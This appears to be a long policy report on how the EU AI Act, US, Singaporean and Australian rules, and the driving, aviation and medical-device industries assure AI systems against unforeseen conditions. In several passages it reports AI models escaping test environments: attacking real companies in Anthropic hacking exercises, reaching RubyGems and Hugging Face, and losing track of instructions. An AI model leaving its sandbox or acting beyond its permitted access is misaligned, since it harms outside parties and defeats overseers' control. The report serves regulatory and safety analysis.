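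Even this leaves a gap for agents that choose their own steps. A shop might ask a general-purpose agent to sort out staffing for December, and the agent might decide to rank the job applicants. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, but neither the provider nor the shop chose it. CERRE points out that the rule on changed purposes assumes someone deliberately decides to deploy a system for something new, and asks the Commission to explain who is responsible when an agent starts a high-risk use on its own.

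### What high-risk providers will have to show

The robustness rules were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, as the National Law Review reports, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. As of December 2026, the duties in Articles 9 and 15 of the Act are therefore law but do not yet bind anyone.

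Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues for as long as the system is in use. To sell a version of the refund agent that also approves instalment plans, the provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate how serious they are in intended use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them. Before the sale, it must test the agent against measures and probability thresholds set in advance. After the sale, it must consider further risks that appear in the monitoring data.

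The article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users adequate information. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this leaves out harm from unanticipated behaviour that emerges in use. The monitoring requirement partly addresses this gap, since the provider should include an unexpected problem at one shop in its risk assessment. But it can do so only after the problem occurs, which is too late to inform the decision to release the agent.

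Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life but gives no figure. The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or in its environment. The article lists backups and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this.

Of these requirements, Gardhouse and colleagues find robustness the best suited to agents, because it doesn't presuppose a single correct answer, but they object that the Act treats it mainly as resistance to technical faults. A payment service that stops responding is such a fault. A court might also read the article as covering the warehouse's new use of "delivered", as an inconsistency in the environment. But the provider would learn this only after the agent had refused valid claims, and "as resilient as possible" doesn't specify what to test beforehand.

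The Act's closest reference to unforeseen conditions is in recital 75, part of its explanatory preamble. The recital includes "unexpected situations" among the things a high-risk system should withstand, and suggests mechanisms that safely stop a system when it operates outside predetermined boundaries. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

For most of the listed uses, including credit decisions, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It checks its own documents and quality procedures, declares that the system complies, and keeps the evidence for the authorities. No independent laboratory has to examine the instalment agent before it goes on sale. Outside assessors are involved mainly with some biometric systems and with products that already need them, such as many medical devices.

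### A draft standard and a Spanish guide

Technical standards are supposed to make words such as "appropriate" more precise. Once the Commission has officially recognised a harmonised standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding requirement. The draft standard for accuracy and robustness is prEN 18229-2, which Spain's AI supervisory agency expects to become the main standard for assessing both (AESIA, 2025). Providers who follow it while it is still a draft do not get this presumption.

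AESIA's guide to robustness, dated December 2025, is not binding either, but it is much more concrete than the Act. The provider first decides how robust the system must be and how to measure this. It then plans experiments, runs them, interprets the results, and repeats these steps until the system reaches the target. In one example, a program classifies complaints as true or false. Testers change 5% of the words in each complaint at random and check whether the program still gives the same answer.

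Reachability, another property in the guide, suits agents better. It concerns whether a system's sequence of actions can lead it to a desired state or to one it must avoid. For the refund agent, one state to avoid would be having refunded more than the order's price. A tester could search for sequences of requests that lead there, such as a partial refund followed by an exchange that is then cancelled.

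AESIA also wants a high-risk system to detect when it is working outside the conditions its provider designed it for. The system should then alert a person and, if nobody responds within a safe time, shut itself down. In its guide, AESIA accepts that unexpected kinds of input may appear after release and asks the provider to build displays that let the deployer watch for a decline in robustness.

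These recommendations go further than Article 15, but the provider still chooses the measures and the pass mark. Neither the random word changes nor the displays would reveal that a familiar word such as "delivered" had taken on a new meaning.

### When a change requires a new assessment

Under the Act, a high-risk system assessed before sale counts as a new system if it is later substantially modified, and it must then be assessed again. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. *Recital 128* of the Act gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example.

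The rules did not initially require an assessment of the ordinary refund agent, and adding a tool does not change that unless the tool gives the agent a high-risk purpose.

Whether the instalment agent needs a new assessment after a change depends on what its provider wrote down. Suppose the shop connects a tool that reads applicants' bank transactions. CERRE includes new external tools among the changes that can affect compliance, since they may give a system new abilities and risks. The agent needs a new assessment if the original one did not cover the tool and the tool changes how accurately the agent judges applicants. It probably doesn't need one if the provider had planned for the tool and tested it.

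A provider therefore has a reason to describe future changes broadly. Under *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online copy of the Act, changes to a system that goes on learning after sale do not count as substantial modifications if the provider has "pre-determined" and documented them. A good plan would state the limits of each change and how the provider will test it, rather than list every tool that the agent might ever need. An authority may not see the difference until something goes wrong.

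CERRE describes a retailer that uses AI to screen applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses the tool to choose employees for promotion and adds video analysis, the modification is probably substantial. The answer is less clear if the retailer only extends the tool to all its vacancies, retrains it on last year's applications, or lowers the score needed for the shortlist. The answer is also unclear if the supplier replaces the underlying language model with a newer version, which is perhaps the most common change to an agent.

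Small changes may add up. Suppose an instalment agent wrongly rejects 2% of applicants, and each of ten routine updates raises the rate by 0.2 percentage points. None of the updates looks substantial, but together they double the error rate. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, though it warns that this would burden providers. It also argues against defining "substantial modification" so broadly that companies avoid improving their systems.

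Updating one system can also impair another that depends on it. In CERRE's example, a planned update to a hospital's program for estimating surgical risk slightly changes what its scores mean. A second program that uses those scores to trigger alarms about patients may then perform worse, although nobody has changed it. The same could happen at a shop where the instalment agent relies on a fraud score. Each provider could correctly report that its own product had not undergone a substantial modification.

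The definition also covers only changes to the AI system. If the warehouse or the payment company changes what its data mean, the agent itself has not changed, so its assessment apparently remains valid. Such a change can do more damage than adding a new tool, which may require a reassessment.

Monitoring has to fill this gap. According to CERRE's *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after sale, keep logs, report serious incidents to the authorities and use the findings in their risk management. Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system's performance and report serious incidents. Gardhouse and colleagues are concerned that the Act requires so little of deployers, who decide which tools and permissions an agent gets. The refund agent is not high-risk, so neither its provider nor its deployer has these duties.

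### Duties for the model underneath

The refund agent may still be built on a model subject to strict rules. The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and are built into other companies' products. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning those whose capabilities are among the most advanced and could cause harm across the EU. These duties have applied since August 2025.

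Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, explains in detail how to do this, and companies can show that they comply with the law by following it.

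Under the Code, providers must consider at least four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks that could arise from the model's capabilities.

The most important requirement for agents is that providers test a model as people will use it, including with tools and the software that turns it into an agent. The tests should be open-ended so they can reveal abilities and behaviour that nobody planned to measure. In an example from Gardhouse and colleagues, an agent manages customer requests over a long period while conditions change, and testers watch for unintended actions. So a provider might have to test its model on work much like handling refunds, even though nobody has to test the finished refund agent.

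Providers must combine these tests with scenarios, estimates of harm and evidence from use, and must normally involve independent evaluators. They must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for uncertainty, later gains in ability and the limits of the assessment. If the risk is unacceptable, they must restrict or hold back the model, add safeguards and assess it again.

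The safety margin is an unusually direct response to dangers that testers cannot foresee, since providers must allow for them without having to identify them. But the Code does not set the size of the margin, and each provider proposes its own. The Code also deals with systemic risks, and an agent that misreads delivery dates doesn't create one, even if it refuses many customers as a result.

Gardhouse and colleagues think the Code works better for single harmful acts than for an agent that slowly adopts a bad strategy during a long task. They add that outside evaluations at set intervals can overlook misuse that develops between them. The 2026 hacking exercises support the first concern, because Claude Mythos 5 lost track of its instructions within a few turns.

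A model's provider must also give companies that build on the model a good understanding of what it can and can't do, but the Act doesn't specify how detailed this information must be.

### What the Commission can enforce

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). In the week before these powers began, the unit that would evaluate models had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

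The hacking incidents gave the Commission its first difficult case. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about them, but the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen said that the Commission's first requests to leading providers asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

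Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could begin that month or in January. The Commission did not confirm this, and a spokesperson said it had only sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). At the start of December 2026, the Commission had announced no formal case or finding against either company.

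### The dispute over research

The companies may argue that the Act does not cover their tests, because it exempts research, testing and development on a model or system before it goes on the market or into service. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which Article 3 defines as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the rules. In Anthropic's exercises, the testers thought they were running a simulation, but the models were attacking real companies. Anthropic could argue that this was a laboratory test that went wrong. The Commission could answer that an environment connected to the internet is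 not a simulation, whatever the testers believed. The definition does not make clear whether classification depends on what the testers planned or on what actually happened. It also refers to a system's intended purpose, which is a poor fit for a general-purpose model.

The Commission takes a broad view of its powers. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Article 55 partly supports this view, because it requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Commission has also said that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public software registry. This implies that at least some duties apply to tests.

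However, Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation centred on placing things on the market. A company normally becomes the provider of a model by offering it in the EU. If it has never offered the model, as with the unreleased research model in one of Anthropic's exercises, it is hard to say which product the duties apply to.

The Commission's case is stronger for models already on sale, because the exemption covers only work done before they go on sale. The Commission can also examine whether a company's general procedures for assessing risk were adequate, without claiming that every experiment is a regulated activity. But no court has ruled on any of this.

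If the exemption covers every test before release, the Act does not apply at the stage when the most serious incidents of 2026 happened, but if it covers very few, companies may avoid realistic tests that would reveal faults. CERRE notes that providers routinely show unreleased models to selected customers, place them on public comparison sites, or send a random share of users to a new version. A provider could reasonably regard each of these as research even though a regulator could regard it as an early release.

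Under Article 60, a provider can test a high-risk system with real people before approval if it submits a plan, registers the test, obtains informed consent, accepts official oversight and can reverse the system's decisions. The instalment agent's provider could test it in ten shops for several months on these terms, and would learn about conditions that no simulation contained. CERRE finds no equivalent provision for general-purpose models or for systems that are not high-risk.

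Gori also points to the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving that the maker was careless, but it would not help a customer who only lost the price of a kettle. A maker can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Showing that it didn't foresee a condition isn't enough, because it may have overlooked something that others could have found.

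### Promises, a lawsuit and drafts in the United States

The US has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. Its main instrument for the most advanced models is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Companies signed the Accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, and its commitments are voluntary. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general.

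Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports the first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor checking a company's controls could have found the open internet connection in Anthropic's exercises. But an auditor can confirm that a company follows its procedures without learning how its agent behaves in an unfamiliar shop.

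The standards agency NIST began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026, emphasizing security, agents' identities and how agents from different companies work together. NIST's standards are normally voluntary, but they could gain legal force if a contract, a regulator or a court later treats them as the measure of reasonable care.

Some US states have binding rules. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and to publish a report when they release a new model. The law expressly covers risks from a company's internal use of its own models, which the EU's AI Act leaves unclear. However, it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.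 This definition excludes faults that nobody could foresee and almost anything that an agent that processes refunds might do.

Foreseeability is also central to California's case against OpenAI. The state sued the company on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, which it calls a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The court has not decided these allegations. If the state wins, the decision could affect how developers test agents sooner than a new law would. A company might then find it risky to say that it hadn't expected an agent to leave its test environment, because the incidents of 2026 have made that danger well known.

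Congress has several competing proposals before it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Under his proposal, developers of the most advanced models would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Soares reports that the European Commission responded to an earlier version of Amodei's proposal by saying the EU already has "everything in place" to enforce safeguards.

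A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress was weaker, at least in parts. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence. The government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

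The difference matters for unforeseen conditions because the government must describe a catastrophe to show a court that it is imminent. If developers had to prove their case before taking a risky step, uncertainty would count against them instead of the government. Such a rule would stop more projects, both dangerous and harmless. Neither text is law, and both concern the most advanced models, not ordinary business agents.

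### Guidance from Singapore and Australia

Singapore's media and technology regulator published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Unlike the AI Act, it starts from the features that make an agent risky. It advises companies to limit an agent's tools, data and independence before deployment, to decide which actions need a person's approval, and to test the agent's whole course of action as well as its final answer. It also recommends gradual release with continued monitoring, because companies can't anticipate every risk.

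In November 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, published *Securing AI testing environments*, which advises organisations that test agents' hacking skills or try agents out in cyber defence. It tells them to work out how an agent could misuse its tools and network access, to give it few permissions and short-lived passwords that they can quickly cancel, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. The guidance warns against relying only on instructions or on a model's built-in safeguards.

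A network barrier, unlike an instruction, works even if an agent has misunderstood its situation. The guidance explicitly excludes agents in ordinary operation, which the Directorate covers in separate advice on adopting agents carefully.

### Who must show what before release

The rules differ most in who sees the evidence. Under the Code of Practice, a model's provider gives the AI Office a report on its safety assessment by the time the model goes on sale. The provider of a high-risk system will usually assess it alone and show its files to an authority on request. California requires developers to publish their accounts, but nobody has to approve them.

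| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Evidence before release, and who receives it | Conditions nobody foresaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Law; duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Risk management, tests and documents; the provider usually assesses itself | "Unexpected situations" appear only in a recital |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Law; the Commission can enforce it | Evaluation and reduction of systemic risks; the AI Office | The voluntary Code asks for open-ended tests and a safety margin |
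| California's Senate Bill 53 | Law | A report on each new advanced model; the public | Covers foreseeable risks only |
| White House Accord | Promise by six companies | Internal controls; an outside auditor | Control standards not yet due |
| Amodei's outline | Proposal | Risk assessments and outside tests; evaluators and government | Would let government block risky training |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary guidance | Limits and tests that suit the agent's use; the company itself | Recommends gradual release and monitoring |
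| Australia's guidance | Voluntary guidance | Secure test environments; the testing organisation itself | Recommends barriers that don't depend on the agent |

The texts that deal most directly with unforeseen conditions have the least legal force, partly because a legislator can't easily punish a company for failing to prepare for something that nobody could describe. Yet several of the voluntary measures would work as clear legal duties, because an authority can check whether a provider has capped an agent's payments, rehearsed a shutdown or released the agent in stages without knowing what will go wrong.

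For now, the provider of the shop's refund agent can release it in any of these places without showing anyone how it behaves when its environment changes. The agent is not high-risk, its mistakes are too small to count as systemic, and its provider is unlikely to have signed the Accord.

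## How do other industries certify machines for open conditions?

Makers of airliners and many medical devices must convince an authority that a product is safe before they sell it, and the European Union requires the same of companies that build driverless vehicles. Nobody can list every kind of weather, traffic or patient these machines will meet, but each industry has developed its own way of approving them. The driverless vehicle industry has recently had to test its method in public.

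### The conditions a driverless car is built for

In driving, the operating envelope is called the operational design domain. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines it as the operating conditions for which a driving system is specifically designed. The regulation, since amended, covers fully automated vehicles that stay in a set area, follow a fixed route between two hubs, or park themselves. The manufacturer sets the domain's boundaries. The vehicle must recognise conditions that include rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings, road type and, where it matters, geographical area.

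The vehicle must also check that these conditions hold before it starts, anticipate leaving them, and respond when one stops holding. At the boundary it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, slowing to a standstill in the safest place available. It should normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, a stop from 40 miles per hour takes about 4.5 seconds and 40 metres. The vehicle may drive off again only when its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone.

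Older safety rules could rely largely on people, such as a pilot who decides not to fly into a storm, to keep a machine within its limits. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that a machine without a driver has to enforce its own limits and needs an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event suddenly pushes it outside them.

They also point out that stopping can be dangerous. The San Francisco fire department counted 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency crews, sometimes because a car had stopped to avoid a situation it couldn't handle. In a worse case, a robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the person, and dragged them along the road as it pulled over.

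### Unknown hazards inside the known conditions

A car can be well inside its operational design domain and still meet something its developers never considered. The international standard ISO 21448 deals with this problem. It covers harm that occurs when nothing in the system has broken, but its specification was incomplete or it isn't good enough at some part of its job. A circumstance that turns such a weakness into dangerous behaviour is called a triggering condition. Harm from malfunctions, such as a failed sensor, is covered by an older standard, ISO 26262.

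Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, describe how the standard divides the scenarios within the operational design domain into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers try to reduce the risk from areas 2 and 3. Suppose a simulated robot keeps hitting shelves in a narrow, cluttered passage that no engineer had thought to test. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), such a scenario moves from area 3 to area 2 as soon as the engineers know about it, and to area 1 once they have changed the system and shown that the remaining risk is acceptable.

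The developer can't count the unknown hazardous scenarios left in area 3. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard requires criteria for how much residual risk is acceptable, evidence that the risk from these scenarios meets those criteria, and monitoring after release. That evidence is hard to get because it takes many test miles to bound the rate of a rare event. Koopman and Widen note that the standard still assumes a developer can write a complete enough specification before deployment.

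For the refund agent, the warehouse's new use of "delivered" would belong in area 3.

### The safety case

Under UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, the developer provides a safety case, a structured argument that the product is safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument is organized as a tree. The top level is a claim such as "this car is acceptably safe in Austin", the levels below it are narrower claims, perhaps "the car stays stopped while a school bus is loading", and the bottom level is evidence such as test results.

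The tree makes gaps easier to see, but UL states that the standard defines neither pass/fail criteria nor acceptable levels of risk. According to Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an assessor must be independent of the developer's team but may work for the same company, and mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, writes with Widen that it leaves the definition of "safe" to the creator of the safety case.

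The more original part of UL 4600 covers what to do when the argument turns out to be wrong. Developers must attach safety performance indicators to claims in the tree. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, such as fewer than one case in ten million miles of a car moving off beside a loading school bus. If the fleet crosses the threshold, the claim is false and someone has to act. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the possible responses, including lower speeds, a smaller operating area, new software and, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet.

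Some indicators count harm that has already happened. The standard requires developers to track early signs too, such as how often an emergency fallback activates unexpectedly. But a claim can be false even when none of its indicators shows a problem, so Ratiu and colleagues suggest checking the indicators themselves. If a car crashes and no lower-level indicator had given a warning, the developer was measuring the wrong things. This is one of the few methods in any industry that treats an unforeseen condition as a fault in the safety argument and looks for such faults continuously, although it finds them only after harm has occurred.

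### What happened with Waymo's cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, does not approve driving systems before release. It acts when a vehicle breaks a federal standard or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. The robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, have the public record that best shows how this works in practice. In such cases, Waymo files a recall report with its own account of the defect and usually fixes it with a software update.

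NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 Waymo vehicles that could run into chains, gates and similar barriers. Gates are common, and Waymo had already listed such collisions as something to improve, but it apparently had not anticipated how its system would sometimes perceive or respond to a barrier. The report gives no further detail, and the space for the cause is blank.

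NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and cited seven collisions since December 2022. Waymo reported nine more to the agency, and none of the sixteen caused an injury. Between 7 November and 26 December 2024, Waymo updated its whole fleet with new software that it says made these collisions much less likely. The last listed collision happened on 11 December, during the update, so it could have involved either the old software or the new. Waymo decided on the formal recall only in May 2025.

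The school-bus recall had a different cause. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and Waymo's cars did stop, but some set off again too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to two features, each reasonable on its own. One made the car move on if it was obstructing a bus or another priority vehicle. The other, released in August 2025, was a new method of predicting what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the car as obstructing the bus, so the car moved on.

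Nobody had foreseen the combination. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, but engineers identified the fault only in October, while looking into a rise in such events. NHTSA had meanwhile opened its own investigation after media reports. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and recalled all 3,067 vehicles in December. At NHTSA's estimate of about two million miles a week, the fleet drove roughly 12 million miles between the first known case and the start of the fix. No collision resulted, though police issued 12 citations.

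The fix did not end the problem. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigators, the car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This time the human fallback failed after the software had acted cautiously. The bus's cameras recorded the event, but an indicator based on the car's log might have missed it, because the log would have included the assistant's answer that the signals were off.

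Five human drivers passed the same bus. Waymo's safety board had considered how often people do this when it decided on the December recall. The comparison is fair if a driverless car only has to match the average driver, but less fair if it should match a careful one.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the recorded violations came after Waymo had declared the update complete. Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but violations that no witness or camera catches don't lead to citations.

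### Shrinking the envelope

In two further recalls in 2026, the remedy didn't depend on understanding the fault. On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected that the water might be too deep, slowed down but still drove in. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places where faster roads were more likely to flood. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this as a change to the system's "approved scope of operation". When Waymo filed the report in May, it was still working on a permanent fix.

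That April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures. A month later, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where people were working. Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it had dealt with the root causes, and resumed in late June with new software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The April remedy had evidently not prepared the cars for work zones marked by cones rather than by ramp closure signs.

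Waymo could act this quickly because it owns every car and knows which software each one runs.

### New international rules for driverless cars

Governments are now moving towards the methods of UL 4600. UN News (2026) reports that new global rules adopted in June require manufacturers to have an audited system for managing safety over a vehicle's whole life and to show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible. The manufacturer must argue in a safety case that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An authority or a designated assessor reviews the case, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs records that a co-chair of the drafting group told the UN's vehicle forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on conventional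 tests.

The rules come in two versions. One is a regulation under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) sent it to them on 30 July, and it will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The other is a global technical regulation, designed also for countries such as the United States that don't use that approval system. NHTSA asked the public in its *Notice and Request for Comment* how the draft might relate to future American rules.

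### Aviation

Aircraft regulators begin with the consequences of a failure. US and European guidance for large aircraft sets a maximum average rate for each level of severity:

| Effect of the failure | Highest rate per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major: clearly reduced safety margins | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious injuries or a few deaths | 1 in 10 million |
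| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Engineers can't observe a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours, so they calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent flight computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that also disables the other computer, the rate rises to about one in 10 million hours, a hundred times too high for a catastrophic failure. A shop that uses one copy of a language model to check another has the same problem, because both copies may misread "delivered" in the same way.

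This arithmetic suits parts that wear out, but software fails when its design is wrong for the situation. The aviation industry therefore checks how software is developed, under a standard called DO-178C. The developer writes down what the software must do, and traces each requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it. The developer also traces the code back to the requirements, so that a reviewer can find any code that serves none. For the most critical software, tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

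Machine learning breaks this chain. A requirement such as "recognise a runway in haze" does not correspond to any single one of the millions of numbers in a neural network. Code coverage tests also reveal little, because processing one photograph runs nearly all of the program's code, whether or not the answer is right.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has worked on a substitute called learning assurance. The developer defines an operational design domain for the learned component, shows that the training and test data represent it properly, checks performance on data kept separate from training, and monitors whether inputs in flight stay within the domain. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI based on this work. They cover systems that assist people or work with them, but not yet the most autonomous ones. EASA's work so far also concentrates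 on models trained on prepared data before use, so it is poorly suited to a general-purpose agent built on a large language model. The developer of such an agent trained the model on a huge range of text and can't show that it represents the work of a particular office.

Even in aviation, a calculation is reliable only if its assumptions about the environment, including the crew, are sound. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, US accident investigators found that Boeing had assumed pilots would quickly recognise and counter an automatic control function that activated in error. Boeing had not tested how pilots would react to the multiple alarms that the underlying fault could set off at once. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide until Boeing had changed it.

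### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission when a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Machine-learning software can improve every few months, so this rule would lead to repeated reviews or outdated software. To avoid both, a manufacturer can describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the original device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission.

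In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers for a list of specific modifications and a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each one, with pass marks fixed beforehand. The manufacturer also has to assess the risks of the changes, including their possible combined effects. A version that misses its pass mark cannot be released, and a change that the plan doesn't describe goes through the usual regulatory process. The device must stay within its intended use.

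One early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart by telling them how to move the probe and capturing the image when the view is good enough. In one study for the authorisation, eight nurses without ultrasound expertise used the software, and five cardiologists judged the images. The FDA later highlighted the manufacturer's change control plan for future modifications. Under such a plan, a manufacturer might retrain the software on more images and release the new version if nurses using it did at least as well on a fixed test.

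The plan works because the manufacturer can say what will change and how to tell whether the result is acceptable. Writing such a plan for replacing the language model inside an agent is much harder, because a new model can change everything the agent does. Like the AI Act's rule on substantial modifications, the plan covers only changes to the product, so it does not apply if a hospital starts to treat a different group of patients.

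### Four points of comparison

| | Driving | Aviation | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the approval describes conditions | Weather, light, roads and area, chosen by the manufacturer | Flight conditions, plus a severity for each failure | Intended use, patients, users and compatible equipment |
| What happens outside them | The vehicle stops in the safest place it can reach | The crew or a backup system takes over | A clinician has to recognise the limit and use another method |
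| What change reopens approval | In the EU, changes to approved characteristics; the US has no prior federal approval | Significant design changes | Significant changes that no plan covers |
| How field failures feed back | Monitoring, investigations, recalls, a smaller operating area | Mandatory reports, compulsory repairs, grounding | Mandatory reports, recalls, corrections |

Aircraft and most medical devices rely on a trained person when conditions become unfamiliar. Driverless cars are most like AI agents because they have to cope at least briefly without such a person, so Waymo's difficulties are more informative than airliners' better record.

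### What fails to transfer to a general-purpose agent

There is no agreed list of conditions for an agent that works in an office or on the open web. Rain, darkness and type of road affect every car, and sensors can measure them. Governments also standardise road signs, but nobody does the same for websites. An assessor could record which sites, languages and file types a provider had tested, but two sites that match on every point may still use "cancel" differently, one to discard a draft and the other to end a subscription.

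The agent may also be unable to tell that it has left familiar conditions. Engineers can build a car's fog detector separately from its steering software, but in an agent, the language model that misunderstands a situation is usually also the one that must judge whether it is unfamiliar. Claude Mythos 5 had considerable evidence that it was on the real internet but kept concluding that it was in a simulation. A separate monitor could flag an unknown web address or an unusually large payment, but it would miss a familiar word with a new meaning. Even a system that detects unfamiliar conditions may respond unsafely, like the car that detected the flood and drove into it.

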